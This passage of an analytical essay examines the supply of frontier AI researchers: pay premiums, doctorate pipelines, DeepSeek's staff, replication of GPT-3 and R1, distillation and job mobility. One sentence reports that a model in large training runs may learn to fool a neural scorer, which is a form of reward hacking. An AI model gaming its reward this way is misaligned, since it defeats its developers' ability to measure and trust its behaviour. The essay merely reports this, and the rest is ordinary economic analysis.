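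Better AI could raise or lower the premium. Jaffe and Sherburn found that a Claude model could supply good judgement cheaply. If that carried over to open-ended research, labs could buy good judgement in bulk, and the premium would fall as quantity began to make up for quality. Epoch AI expects the premium to rise, because a researcher with excellent intuitions will be able to direct far more work when most of the staff are AI agents.

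### Pay below the very top

If capable people in general were scarce, labs would compete for ordinary good researchers as well as stars. Chinese labs seem to have done this for a while and then stopped, at least for newcomers. Wei Xiaokang, who used to run recruitment at ByteDance and Meituan, describes the change in *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵”* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In 2023 and 2024, when dozens of companies were building large models, a new PhD with no experience could earn 3 to 4 million yuan a year (very roughly half a million dollars). By 2026 only a few serious competitors remained, and some graduates with papers at top conferences and internships at leading model companies couldn't get an interview.

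Wei still thinks 100 million yuan a year is "not expensive" for a top person, because training budgets run to tens of billions. He thinks people who open up new directions are always scarce, but that even the hundred best people in foundation models are now in oversupply. He may be slightly biased toward seeing a surplus, since he has his own start-up and thinks the people left over should move into AI applications.

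By contrast, *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article by the technology outlet 36Kr published by 华尔街见闻, describes pay rising at every level. It reports that an ordinary algorithm researcher would now accept no less than 2 million yuan, up from about 1 million a year earlier. Both accounts could be true if companies are competing harder for people with experience on large models while hiring fewer people without it. In that case, experience is scarce, but ability is much less so.

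### Other reasons to pay so much

Companies may be paying partly for information. According to 36Kr, they are really competing for "recipes", researchers' term for the choices of model size, data mix and training method behind a model, along with the tricks that made them work. One headhunter says that only about 200 people in China can lead a large pretraining effort. People with fresh secrets are rare because few took part in the work, and their value to employers should fall as other labs learn the same things. One could test this by comparing offers to two equally accomplished researchers, one who has just left a frontier lab and one who left 18 months ago. If the second offer were far lower, the labs would mostly be paying for secrets.

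Rivalry between labs can also raise pay by itself. 宁明亮Seerning argues that a company bids according to what it would lose if a competitor got the person. OpenAI's researchers presumably weren't much more skilled in August 2025 than in May, but after Meta started bidding, OpenAI gave some research and engineering staff one-time bonuses, some worth millions of dollars. Bidding also moves people around, but the bidder doesn't necessarily end up with more of them. By one count that 宁明亮Seerning cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. If rivalry explains most of the premium, pay should fall sharply when a rich bidder drops out, even if the remaining labs' compute budgets stay the same. If the superstar effect explains it, pay should follow those budgets more closely.

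Management skill probably explains less. Many senior researchers run teams, and Epoch AI gives the example of Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who recently described himself as a manager. But the average chief executive in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, made $22.8 million in 2025, and Dario Amodei made $18 million running Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. A company that only wanted a good manager wouldn't normally need to pay $100 million, although one of Oracle's two chief executives made $627.5 million that year. In Anthropic's visa filings, the highest base salary for a technical manager was $850,000, below the $1.38 million maximum for other technical staff. But the filings leave out equity, and Anthropic gives new researchers and senior executives the same job title. A better test would be whether people who manage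 nobody get offers as large as people who run big teams.

Finally, some researchers may really be ten times as good as their colleagues. This could happen if several skills multiply together, as Epoch AI suggests they might. Someone 60% better than a typical colleague at each of five skills would be about ten times as productive (1.6^5 ≈ 10.5). Pay can't settle whether such people exist, because a researcher who was only 1% better could earn the same amount. A direct test would be to give highly paid researchers and their less famous colleagues the same compute and the same open-ended problem for several months, then compare the results without knowing whose they were. Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment is somewhat similar, but it uses short, ready-made tasks, which give researchers little chance to show a talent for finding the right problem.

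## How quickly can more people learn to do it?

If labs lack experienced people more than able ones, the size of the talent pool depends on how quickly able people can get experience. People join the pool as they learn the work, and leave when they retire, change careers or let their skills go out of date. The CEA lists three ways into and out of the American AI workforce: university training, migration and switching from other work. Migration doesn't change the size of the worldwide pool, and neither do moves between labs, such as from OpenAI to Meta.

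Suppose the pool has 5,000 people, somewhat below the low estimate of 7,100, and loses 10% of them a year. The 10% is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured the rate. If E people join each year and nobody leaves in their first year, the pool has 4,500 + E people after one year. After two years it has 0.9 × (4,500 + E) + E, or 4,050 + 1.9E. For the pool to double to 10,000 in that time, about 3,130 people would have to join each year.

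Adding 5,000 people therefore takes 6,260 newcomers, because 1,260 of them replace people who leave. Better retention would reduce the number of replacements, but even if nobody left, the pool would still need 5,000 newcomers, or 2,500 a year.

The newcomers also have to be ready on time. Someone who joins in mid-2028 after a doctorate of typical length must have started it in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out, while someone who needs only six months of preparation can start at the end of 2027.

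### Doctorates

The doctorate is the slowest and best-documented route. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* counts 2,595 people who earned computing doctorates in the United States in 2024. Their median age was 30.8, and they had typically spent 5.7 years in the programme. The National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* reports that the number of these doctorates grew 50% over ten years, or about 4% a year. At that rate, the number would double in 17 years.

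Demand for AI skills has grown much faster than the supply of new doctorates. The CEA found that job postings asking for AI software skills grew by 31.7% a year between 2015 and 2022, while doctorates relevant to that work grew by 2.9% a year. It compared only the growth rates because postings and degrees measure different things.

The number of computing doctorates awarded each year has jumped recently, but it will probably fall again. In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers North American university departments, doctorates rose 14.4% in a year, while new doctoral enrollments fell 12.8%. The graduates came from the large intakes of the early 2020s. The smaller intake of autumn 2025 will mostly finish around 2031.

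Universities have plenty of applicants. The Computing Research Association counted 47,267 applications and 5,955 offers, or about one offer for every eight applications. An individual's chances are harder to work out, because people apply to several departments and fewer departments reported applications than offers. Maryland Today's *UMD Among Top 5 Doctorate Producers in 5 Critical Tech Areas* describes research suggesting that extra federal funding raises the output of science and engineering doctorates roughly one for one, but a government that paid for more places today would wait nearly six years for the graduates.

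Most of these graduates don't specialise in AI, either. Inside Higher Ed reported that 28% specialised in AI or machine learning in an earlier edition of the Taulbee survey. At that share, about 730 of the American graduates of 2024 would have been AI specialists. About 62% of new American computing doctorates with a known first job went into industry in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association. At that rate, all companies together would get roughly 450 AI specialists a year, a seventh of the 3,130 newcomers in the example.

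China trains more scientists and engineers than the United States, but it is unclear how many of them work on computing. The National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026) counts 53,400 science and engineering doctorates in China in 2022 and 44,700 in the United States, which China overtook in 2019. The CEA, using different definitions, put China's total 99% above the American total, up from 65% in 2018. China's published statistics count computer science as engineering, so neither source shows how many of these people could work on AI.

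### Shorter routes

Many people enter computing from other fields. Only 37.9% of the 2024 doctoral graduates in computing had a bachelor's degree in the same broad field, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Some of the others came from closely related fields, since a bachelor's degree in mathematics or electrical engineering would count as a different field.

Others switch after finishing their training. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was a theoretical physicist before he worked on AI. Physicists and mathematicians already know most of the mathematics that model training uses, and many of them have run experiments or large simulations. An engineer who has kept big clusters running at a cloud company may need even less retraining, at least for infrastructure work. Because people can switch, the CEA counted potential AI workers by field of study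 rather than current job. Nobody seems to have measured how long such people take to become useful in a lab.

Labs have been fairly open to people without a machine learning background. OpenAI has run a six-month paid residency for researchers and engineers from other fields, such as physics and neuroscience, and the CEA notes that OpenAI has hired researchers straight out of high school. But junior people make up a shrinking share of technical hires, at least at Anthropic, so labs may now be open mainly to people who have already proved themselves elsewhere, and they seem less willing to wait while somebody learns.

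Research fellowships in AI safety, which usually last a few months and pair a beginner with an experienced researcher, also train people quickly. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and by one estimate the fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. That is close to the number of newcomers in the example, but few of them will have worked on pretraining, and many will need more supervision before they can run a project alone.

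People can also teach themselves on small open projects, which don't require admission. Keller Jordan developed Muon, an optimizer that other labs have since used, while competing to train a small language model as fast as possible, and OpenAI later hired him. Nobody counts the people who try this and don't succeed, so it's hard to tell how unusual his success is.

### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a strong team whose members mostly trained in one country and, according to the popular account, were young and inexperienced. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023, and by January 2025 its R1 model was close to the best American models. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, to look up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers.

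They could trace the institutions of 201 authors. Of these, 111 (55%) had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had at some point been affiliated with an American one, most for a single year. Their update for Stanford's Hoover Institution (2026) adds two later papers, including the report on the V4 model. The number of authors had grown to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had only been at Chinese institutions. So the company took on many more people without relying much more on foreign training.

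DeepSeek's authors were not beginners, though. Zegart and Johnston compared them with the people credited on OpenAI's o1 model and found a median h-index of 7 at DeepSeek and 6 at OpenAI. An h-index of 7 means that seven of a researcher's papers have each been cited at least seven times. DeepSeek's median author had fewer citations (249 against 338), but the 31 people who had worked on all five DeepSeek papers had a median of 501. Most of that group had learned to do research before they learned to build frontier models.

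The papers also give a rough idea of how fast a team can absorb new people. DeepSeek credited 105 people with research and engineering on its V2 model in May 2024 and 148 on V3 that December. By April 2026 the list for V4 had nearly 300, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). If the company used the same rules for crediting people each time, its technical team roughly doubled in 16 months, faster than the pool in the example. But a company can grow by hiring people who already have the skills, which doesn't make the pool larger.

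It is less clear how well DeepSeek kept the people it trained. In January 2026, The Star's *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release* inferred from a new version of the R1 paper that all 18 core scientists were still there. Three months later, the V4 report marked ten of its authors as having left. KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* says at least five key researchers had left for Tencent, Xiaomi, ByteDance and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai since the second half of 2025. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* argues that DeepSeek lost people, and its lead over Chinese rivals, because Liang neither built a business that made money nor found a large partner. The Hoover Institution reports that the inner group of 31 appears on all seven papers, but some of them may have left, since a report can credit former employees.

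Some of the biographical data is probably wrong. OpenAlex has to decide which papers belong to which person, and many Chinese researchers share a name. The American institutions that Zegart and Johnston list for DeepSeek's authors include a cancer centre, a children's hospital, Pfizer and an electric power institute. They also describe Liang as moving between China and the United States, although most accounts place his whole education and career in China. Mix-ups like these would make the team look more experienced and more international than it was. The 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff on the V3 paper may have lowered the medians.

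Even with perfect data, one successful company couldn't show how often this approach works. Other Chinese companies presumably hired similar graduates and got weaker results, but nobody has traced their authors in the same way. Other approaches have also worked in China. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* points out that Yang Zhilin, who founded DeepSeek's rival Moonshot, earned his doctorate in the United States, at Carnegie Mellon. Still, DeepSeek is good evidence that a team can reach the frontier without many people who have worked at an American lab. It is much weaker evidence that a team could do so without American know-how, because DeepSeek's staff could read American papers.

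### What slows people down

Large training runs are expensive, and some skills are hard to practise without them. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost roughly $480 million in compute, far more than any university could spend on teaching. A student can learn a lot from small models, including how to write the code and read a loss curve. But someone who trained only the smaller of Marin's models would not have had to deal with the loss spikes in the larger one.

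There may not be enough big training runs for everyone to learn on. If ten newcomers had learned the work on each of the 95 notable models of 2025, that would have made 950 people, less than a third of the number in the example, and many of those models were far from the frontier. But ten per model is only a guess, and a lab that wanted to train more people could probably put more of them on each run. Labs also spend most of their research compute on experiments and unreleased models, and people learn from those too. AI agents that can write and explain code may also help people learn the implementation work faster.

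Experienced teachers are also scarce. A tenure-track professor in the typical North American department produces about 0.45 new doctorates a year, according to the Computing Research Association. Among new computing doctorates in the United States with a job lined up, the share going to universities (not counting postdoctoral posts) fell from 53% in 2004 to 28% in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The number going to universities still rose from 206 to 378 because there were many more graduates. Stanford HAI found that all of the growth in new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada between 2022 and 2024 went to academia. That should help with general research training in a few years, but most professors have never worked on a frontier run, so they can't teach people how to do one.

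Most people who have done frontier AI work are at the labs, but the labs' rapid growth may not mean that they are training newcomers very quickly. At Anthropic, people who joined in the past year outnumber those who were already there, though few of its technical hires were junior. Most of the rest presumably had years of software or research experience, and it is unknown how many had ever trained a large model.

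## How much spreads through papers, code and released models?

People who have never worked at a frontier lab can still learn a good deal from the papers, technical reports, training code, shared software and open-weight models that labs and others release. DeepSeek's staff could read American papers, and anyone can now download the trained parameters of a strong open-weight model and experiment with it. Know-how spreads this way without anyone changing jobs, but each of these channels leaves something out.

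### What each channel carries

A research paper describes an idea and gives evidence that it worked, which is often enough for others to use the idea if it is simple. A competent engineer could add QK-Norm, the change that stopped Marin's loss spikes, after reading about it. But Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013, so readers need to judge which few of them matter. Papers also tend to leave out failures. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) singles out the paper on DeepSeek's R1 model as one that records some. The R1 team wrote that they had not used a neural network to score the model's answers, because in large training runs a model may learn to fool the scorer, and knowing this could save another team weeks of work.

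A technical report usually accompanies a new model, and the fuller ones give its size, design and hyperparameters (the settings people choose before training). Finding good settings means running many trials, which gets expensive for a large model. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that tried to copy OpenAI's GPT-3, reused OpenAI's published settings because it could not afford to search for its own. Ben Cottier, who described this example in his 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, estimated that knowing the settings saved anyone copying GPT-3 about 8% of the total compute (90% confidence interval 1% to 20%). But a list of settings doesn't explain why they work, so a team with a different model size or different chips may have to search again.

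Training code is more exact than a paper because it contains thousands of small decisions that papers leave out, and people can run it without understanding it. But it doesn't show which decisions matter, and its writers made many of those decisions to suit their own machines. A researcher who had trained large models at a lab told Cottier that every company has to design its training around its own hardware. Code also usually comes without the data, which the Hugging Face engineers rate as the largest influence on the result.

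Shared software lets engineers do work that took others years to learn. Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed split the training of one model across thousands of chips, and EleutherAI and Meta both used them. Nvidia has a good reason to give such software away, since people who train large models buy a lot of its chips. Engineers who rely on these libraries may be stuck when the software breaks, though, because they have never done the work by hand.

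People can run an open-weight model, adapt it to new tasks and study how it behaves. Its files show its size and architecture, but not what data went into it, which experiments failed or what went wrong during training. The main benefit for learners is that they can skip pretraining, which needs the most expensive single run, and practise post-training on a model that somebody else paid for. Many people seem to do this. The number of models that people uploaded to Hugging Face each year more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Most of them are probably adaptations of a much smaller number of original models.

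### How others copied GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020, but did not release the weights or the training code. Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3, and recorded who built each one, what it cost and which published material its builders used. He then estimated how much each kind of publication had sped up the builders' work. He left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part.

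DeepMind had trained a better model than GPT-3 by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta was the first to deliberately copy GPT-3, with OPT-175B, which it released in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. Most of that time passed before Meta started the project, which Cottier estimated took 78 days.

| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
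| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Copying cost Meta about an eighth as much as inventing, partly because it used newer chips that could be up to six times as efficient, and partly because it had access to published methods and free software.

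Cottier concluded that the main obstacle for everyone else was the cost of compute, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right experience. He estimated that a core team needed at least two years of experience between them in training models with billions of parameters. Compute could make up for some missing experience, and his model of this trade-off is simple enough to work through. At the list price of a cloud company, the calculations in GPT-3's final run would have cost about $0.8 million in 2022 if the chips had run at their theoretical top speed. The real cost depends on three things:

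- how much compute the team uses in total, as a multiple of the final run;
- what share of the chips' top speed it achieves;
- what share of the list price it pays.

A top lab might use twice the compute of the final run, get 50% of top speed from its chips and pay 30% of the list price because it owns them. It would spend $0.8 million × 2 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or about $1 million. A less experienced team might need five times the compute of the final run, reach 30% of top speed and pay 63% of the list price. It would spend $8 million to $9 million. Cheaper chips explain a factor of about two in that difference, and skill a factor of about four. Cottier thought four people with two years' experience between them could do it on the larger budget. He said his cost model was very simplified, but was 70% confident that its implications were roughly right.

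He also estimated how much sooner other groups would have finished their models if OpenAI had published its training code. His best guess was two months (90% confidence interval one to six months) for EleutherAI, whose model was smaller than OpenAI's, and two weeks (one to six weeks) for Meta. EleutherAI had worked on its code for more than a year, mostly with part-time volunteers, while Meta had full-time engineers and its own software. The time saved is a similar share of each project, about a seventh for EleutherAI and a little under a fifth for Meta. He estimated that not having a large enough dataset delayed EleutherAI by four weeks. These are one researcher's guesses from public records and a few interviews, and they can't be checked directly because OpenAI never released the code.

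DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips. Cottier thinks they lacked a clear idea of how useful a model like GPT-3 would be and how predictably language models improve with size. DeepMind was paying more attention to this than Google, which took about 18 months to produce a better model. If he is right, the most valuable thing OpenAI's strongest rivals learned from its paper was that the approach worked. A company also reveals this by selling a model, even if it publishes nothing else.

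### How others copied DeepSeek's R1

Five years after GPT-3, others copied a new method much faster, though on a much smaller scale. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI did not explain how o1 was trained. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, and described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

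The recipe starts from DeepSeek's ordinary language model, V3. The team first trained it on a few thousand worked examples, mainly to teach it how to format its answers. They then used reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem several times, simple rules scored each attempt on whether the answer was right and in the correct format, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. DeepSeek had published the algorithm for this last step, GRPO, in 2024. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the recipe the de facto reference for training reasoning models with reinforcement learning.

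DeepSeek didn't publish the training data or many of the settings. One version of the paper has "xxx" in place of the data's web address. Fortune (2025) reported that a Hugging Face project called Open R1 aimed to fill these gaps. According to the log in Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), the first parts of a training pipeline were ready on 2 February. On 10 February the project released 220,000 worked solutions generated with R1, and models trained on them matched the small models that DeepSeek had released alongside R1. By 26 May it had a 7-billion-parameter model that did slightly better than DeepSeek's equivalent on three tests out of four. This completed only the first of three planned steps. The log has no entry for finishing the other two, which would have rebuilt the reinforcement learning.

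Other groups concentrated on the reinforcement learning. In March, ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong released *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for doing it at scale. A Berkeley project called TinyZero reproduced some of R1's behaviour with about 300 lines of core code on minimal hardware, according to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025). By May there were enough copies for a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which compared 15 models from outside DeepSeek trained with this kind of reinforcement learning. The survey also collected from the copies some settings that DeepSeek had not published, such as typical learning rates for the smaller models.

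Ten of the 15 started from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models, and three from small models that DeepSeek released with R1, so most of these teams didn't need to know how to pretrain a model. The largest model in the comparison had 32 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion. The copies show that a few people can learn the method from a paper within weeks, but not that the same people could have trained R1.

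R1 was quicker to copy than GPT-3 partly because people could try its method on a small model. GPT-3's achievement depended on its size, so copying it meant paying to train a model just as big. By 2025, far more people also had some experience with language models, and there were far better open-weight models to start from.

### Distillation

Eight of the projects that Zhang and colleagues surveyed built their own collections of worked solutions, and all eight used at least some text that R1 had written. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Developers gather questions, have the stronger model (the teacher) answer them, throw out the wrong answers and train a weaker model (the student) to imitate the rest. Training lowers the average of −log p(c | q), where q is a question, c is the teacher's solution and p is the probability that the student assigns to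 that solution. This quantity shrinks as the student assigns the teacher's solutions a higher probability and so learns to write like the teacher.

Distillation can work with surprisingly little data. One project, LIMO, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on only 817 carefully chosen examples, some of them written by human experts, and it scored 57.1% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size scored 72.6% after about 800,000 examples. Another project, Light-R1, reached 73.0% with about 76,000. (With 30 problems, each one is worth more than three percentage points, so small differences mean little.)

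The student acquires some of the teacher's ability, but the student's developers learn little about how to build the teacher. The teacher's answers show them what a good solution looks like, but almost nothing about how its builders chose the data, rescued an unstable run or decided which experiments to pay for. A team that distils a model practises collecting data, filtering it and fine-tuning, which are useful but fairly common skills. In terms of Collins's study of lasers, the team is like a laboratory that buys a working laser from another laboratory and can use it but can't build the next version.

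Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*, a Swedish article that draws on The Economist, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has also warned that distillation can bring a company close to the frontier but not necessarily past it. It also says that American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from about 5% in early 2024, and that rivals can't easily extract the resulting abilities from a finished model. But R1 got its reasoning ability largely from reinforcement learning, and its imitators picked up a good part of it in mathematics. Extraction may be harder for long tasks that need tools and many steps, because a single answer shows less of what the model did.

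Companies use distillation on a large scale, and labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Realtid reports, Anthropic was accusing five Chinese companies of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. American labs may also distil Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's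 *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a claim that the American lab Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

Distillation makes it harder to count skilled people. A company with few experienced researchers can use it to build a fairly strong model, so a good model is weaker evidence of what its makers know than it was when everybody had to train from scratch.

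### The labs are publishing less

In 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers would publish less about their language models, mainly to protect their commercial advantage, and this is what happened. According to Stanford HAI, developers of notable models released their training code about as often as they withheld it in 2020. In 2025, 80 of the 95 notable models came without training code, and only four came with fully open-source code. The most common way to release a model that year, used for 45 of the 95, was to let customers send it requests over the internet without giving them the weights.

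Companies working alone also produced fewer of the most-cited AI papers, with 19 of the top 100 from 2022 but only six from 2024. The fall in companies' contribution is probably smaller than this, because Stanford HAI puts papers that companies wrote with universities in a separate category. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024, more than the total for industry alone. The ranking of recent papers may also change as citations build up. The Information reports that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, is urging academics to publish more open research in response to the frontier companies' secrecy.

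Another reason for the decline is that researchers are moving from universities to companies. Miserocchi and colleagues had matched 150,000 computer science authors to online profiles, and they used the career histories to see where those with doctorates worked three years after graduating. Between the graduating classes of 2005 and 2020, the share in universities fell from 61% to 47%, while the share at six big technology companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%.

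Publishing a paper makes a researcher more likely to move. The International Conference on Learning Representations makes all its submissions public, including rejected ones, along with the reviewers' scores. This let economists compare researchers whose papers were accepted with those whose similar papers were rejected. Luck matters a lot near the cut-off. When another leading conference had two sets of judges review some of the same papers in 2014, the second set rejected 60% of those the first had accepted.

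To make the comparison fair, the economists gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in reviewers' scores, age, education and previous jobs. They left out anyone who already worked at one of the six companies. Accepted authors were about 3 percentage points more likely to be at one of those companies a year later, and 4.5 to 6.7 points more likely after two to three years. Among students and postdoctoral researchers, the effect reached 9.4 points after three years. Even after this weighting, accepted papers had slightly higher average scores, and accepted authors may have differed in unrecorded ways, such as how much they wanted to work in industry.

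Separately, Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers whose first recorded move was to one of the six companies with researchers whose first move was to a tenure-track university job. Five years later, the company group's publications had fallen by about 57% relative to the university group's. The fall was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers.

From these figures, Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year go unwritten or unpublished because researchers choose big companies over universities, along with nearly 2,000 papers in other areas of computer science. They caution that the researchers who joined companies had been publishing more each year before they moved. The estimate is too high if they were doing so to get hired, since their output would then have dropped anyway, and too low if their output would have kept rising.

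The missing papers amount to under 2% of the roughly 62,000 AI conference papers that Stanford HAI counted for 2024, although the two sources define AI differently. Their quality matters more than their number. Researchers who joined the six companies became 10 percentage points less likely to publish anything that others cited, but more likely to publish AI papers that ranked among the most cited. Either the companies were still publishing some of their best work, or a famous employer's name was attracting citations. The data stop in 2023, before the drop in industry's share of the top 100, and the six companies don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, so the fall in publishing among people who join a frontier lab today is probably larger.

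### Why patent citations are a poor measure

Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers' patenting rises nearly sixfold when they move to companies. A patent has to describe the invention, so these patents could make up for some of the missing papers. Stanford HAI uses patents to measure how fast AI knowledge spreads, by counting the time from a patent's publication to its first citation by a later patent. For most AI patents, this is two to three years.

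That figure is a poor measure of how fast a training method spreads between labs. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after the inventor files it, and the figure counts time only from publication. Anyone who builds on the invention must file their own patent before a citation can appear, and they may have been using the idea for years by then. Most of the people who copied R1's recipe published code and models, which wouldn't show up in patent citations. Labs that keep a method secret don't patent it either, since a patent would reveal it.

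Many AI patents also have little to do with frontier models. Denmark's, for example, are concentrated in energy and wind power, according to Stanford HAI. Citation rates are hard to compare between countries, because patents mostly cite others from the same country and citation habits vary. Stanford HAI found that 44% of Chinese AI patents remained uncited, compared with 19% of American ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese ideas spread slowly. Hugging Face was rebuilding a Chinese lab's training pipeline within about two weeks of its release.

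## How much travels with people who change jobs?

Labs publish less than they used to, but their researchers still change employers. A researcher who moves to a rival isn't allowed to take code or documents. She keeps what she has learned, though, and that may be a great deal, because some of the best ideas in the field fit into a few sentences.

### What a new hire brings

Algorithmic insights are the easiest thing to take to a new job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a departing researcher may not even know an idea is secret, because everyone around her used it every day.

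Practical skill spreads more slowly, because people learn it by working alongside someone who has it. When Marin's training loss kept spiking, the team asked outsiders for advice and got opposite answers. Someone who has been through twenty large training runs could probably give a better answer, and several colleagues might be able to after working with her for a year. The laser builders Collins studied learned in much the same way.

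New hires also know which experiments failed at their old lab, and labs rarely publish their failures. Suppose a lab plans ten experiments at $20 million each, and a new hire knows that three of them have already failed elsewhere. If those three would also fail on the lab's own models, she saves it $60 million by advising it to skip them. Sharing this kind of knowledge must be very hard to police, because an experiment that nobody runs leaves no evidence.

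Finally, a new hire brings contacts. She knows who at the old lab solved which problem and which of those people might be willing to move too.

People who change jobs leave much behind, including the code, the data and the tools that their old lab built around its own chips. Someone from a big team also knows only part of how the lab builds its models.

Older research on patents supports this idea, which economists call learning by hiring. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, followed engineers who left American firms for foreign ones and found that they built on their old firms' ideas more often than their new colleagues did. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of IBM, found that the quality of inventors' work helped explain which of them other firms hired away. Knowledge also flows back to the old employer. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* found that semiconductor firms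 that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that had hired them. This fits Oettl and Agrawal's (2008) suggestion that knowledge travels through inventors' friendships with colleagues and neighbours. But Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge* describes research on companies whose methods fit together so tightly that employees resist a newcomer's way of doing things.

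### What job records show about AI workers

The recent studies of AI cover workers in the broad sense, most of whom have never been near a frontier model. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, asked whether American companies benefit from the AI work of the firms they hire from. Such a benefit is a spillover, because the hiring company didn't pay for the original work. They searched about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI terms and found 1.2 million AI workers. (They first had to throw out about 135,000 records, including ones where "ai" was a French verb or "CV" meant curriculum vitae instead of computer vision.)

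They then scored each of 3,502 listed companies on the share of staff doing AI work at the firms it hired AI workers from. If a company hired three AI workers from a firm where 10% of the staff did AI work and one from a firm where 2% did, its score would be 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%. They tested whether companies with higher scores sold more than others in the same industry that used similar amounts of materials, capital and labour.

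Doubling the score went with only about 0.35% higher sales. Earlier studies had found an effect four to six times as large for ordinary IT staff, but IT staff make up about 2% of the workforce and AI workers only about 0.2%. Relative to the size of each workforce, the AI effect is about 1.7 to 2.5 times the IT effect. This is roughly how Wang and colleagues conclude that AI spillovers are two to three times as large for their scale.

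The gains also depended on the kind of firm people had left. Wang and colleagues looked separately at "lean" firms, where many employees build prototypes or run controlled experiments, and "flat" firms, which have few layers of management for their size. Once they accounted for either trait, the amount of AI work at the old firm no longer mattered. When they included both traits, only flatness mattered. They think people from such firms have done a wider range of work, and they found that these people held more job titles at once and got bigger pay rises when they moved.

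I'm less sure what the flatness result means.

Wang and colleagues divided a firm's number of employees by its number of management levels, counting at most 12 levels. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and six levels scores 10. The measure therefore mostly tracks size, so the result may only mean that people from big companies bring more with them. Earlier research found this for IT staff, but Wang and colleagues argue that AI is different.

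Better companies may also simply attract people from better places. To account for this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements, which affect who can move but presumably not how well the hiring company is run. The estimated effects stayed in the same direction but grew so much that the researchers relied only on the direction.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar database of about 535 million records to track AI workers who moved between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The tenth of companies that hired the most AI workers took 55.8% of those who moved in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. For other workers the share stayed at about 83%, so AI hiring became more like other hiring in how concentrated it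 was.

But the leading companies changed more often in AI hiring than in other hiring. Li and colleagues ranked companies with PageRank, which scores a company higher if it attracts people from other high-scoring companies. About 73% of the top American companies in AI hiring were still at the top a year later, compared with about 91% of the top companies in other hiring. In Southeast Asia, only 32% of the top companies in AI hiring stayed at the top.

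When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, its market value was about 2.3% higher the following year, after accounting for its assets and number of workers. About 140 companies moved sharply up the ranking, and their value rose by roughly 10% compared with similar companies that hadn't. The evidence for a link with profits was weaker. Li and colleagues can't tell whether the new hires brought useful knowledge or whether the companies' good prospects attracted both investors and researchers.

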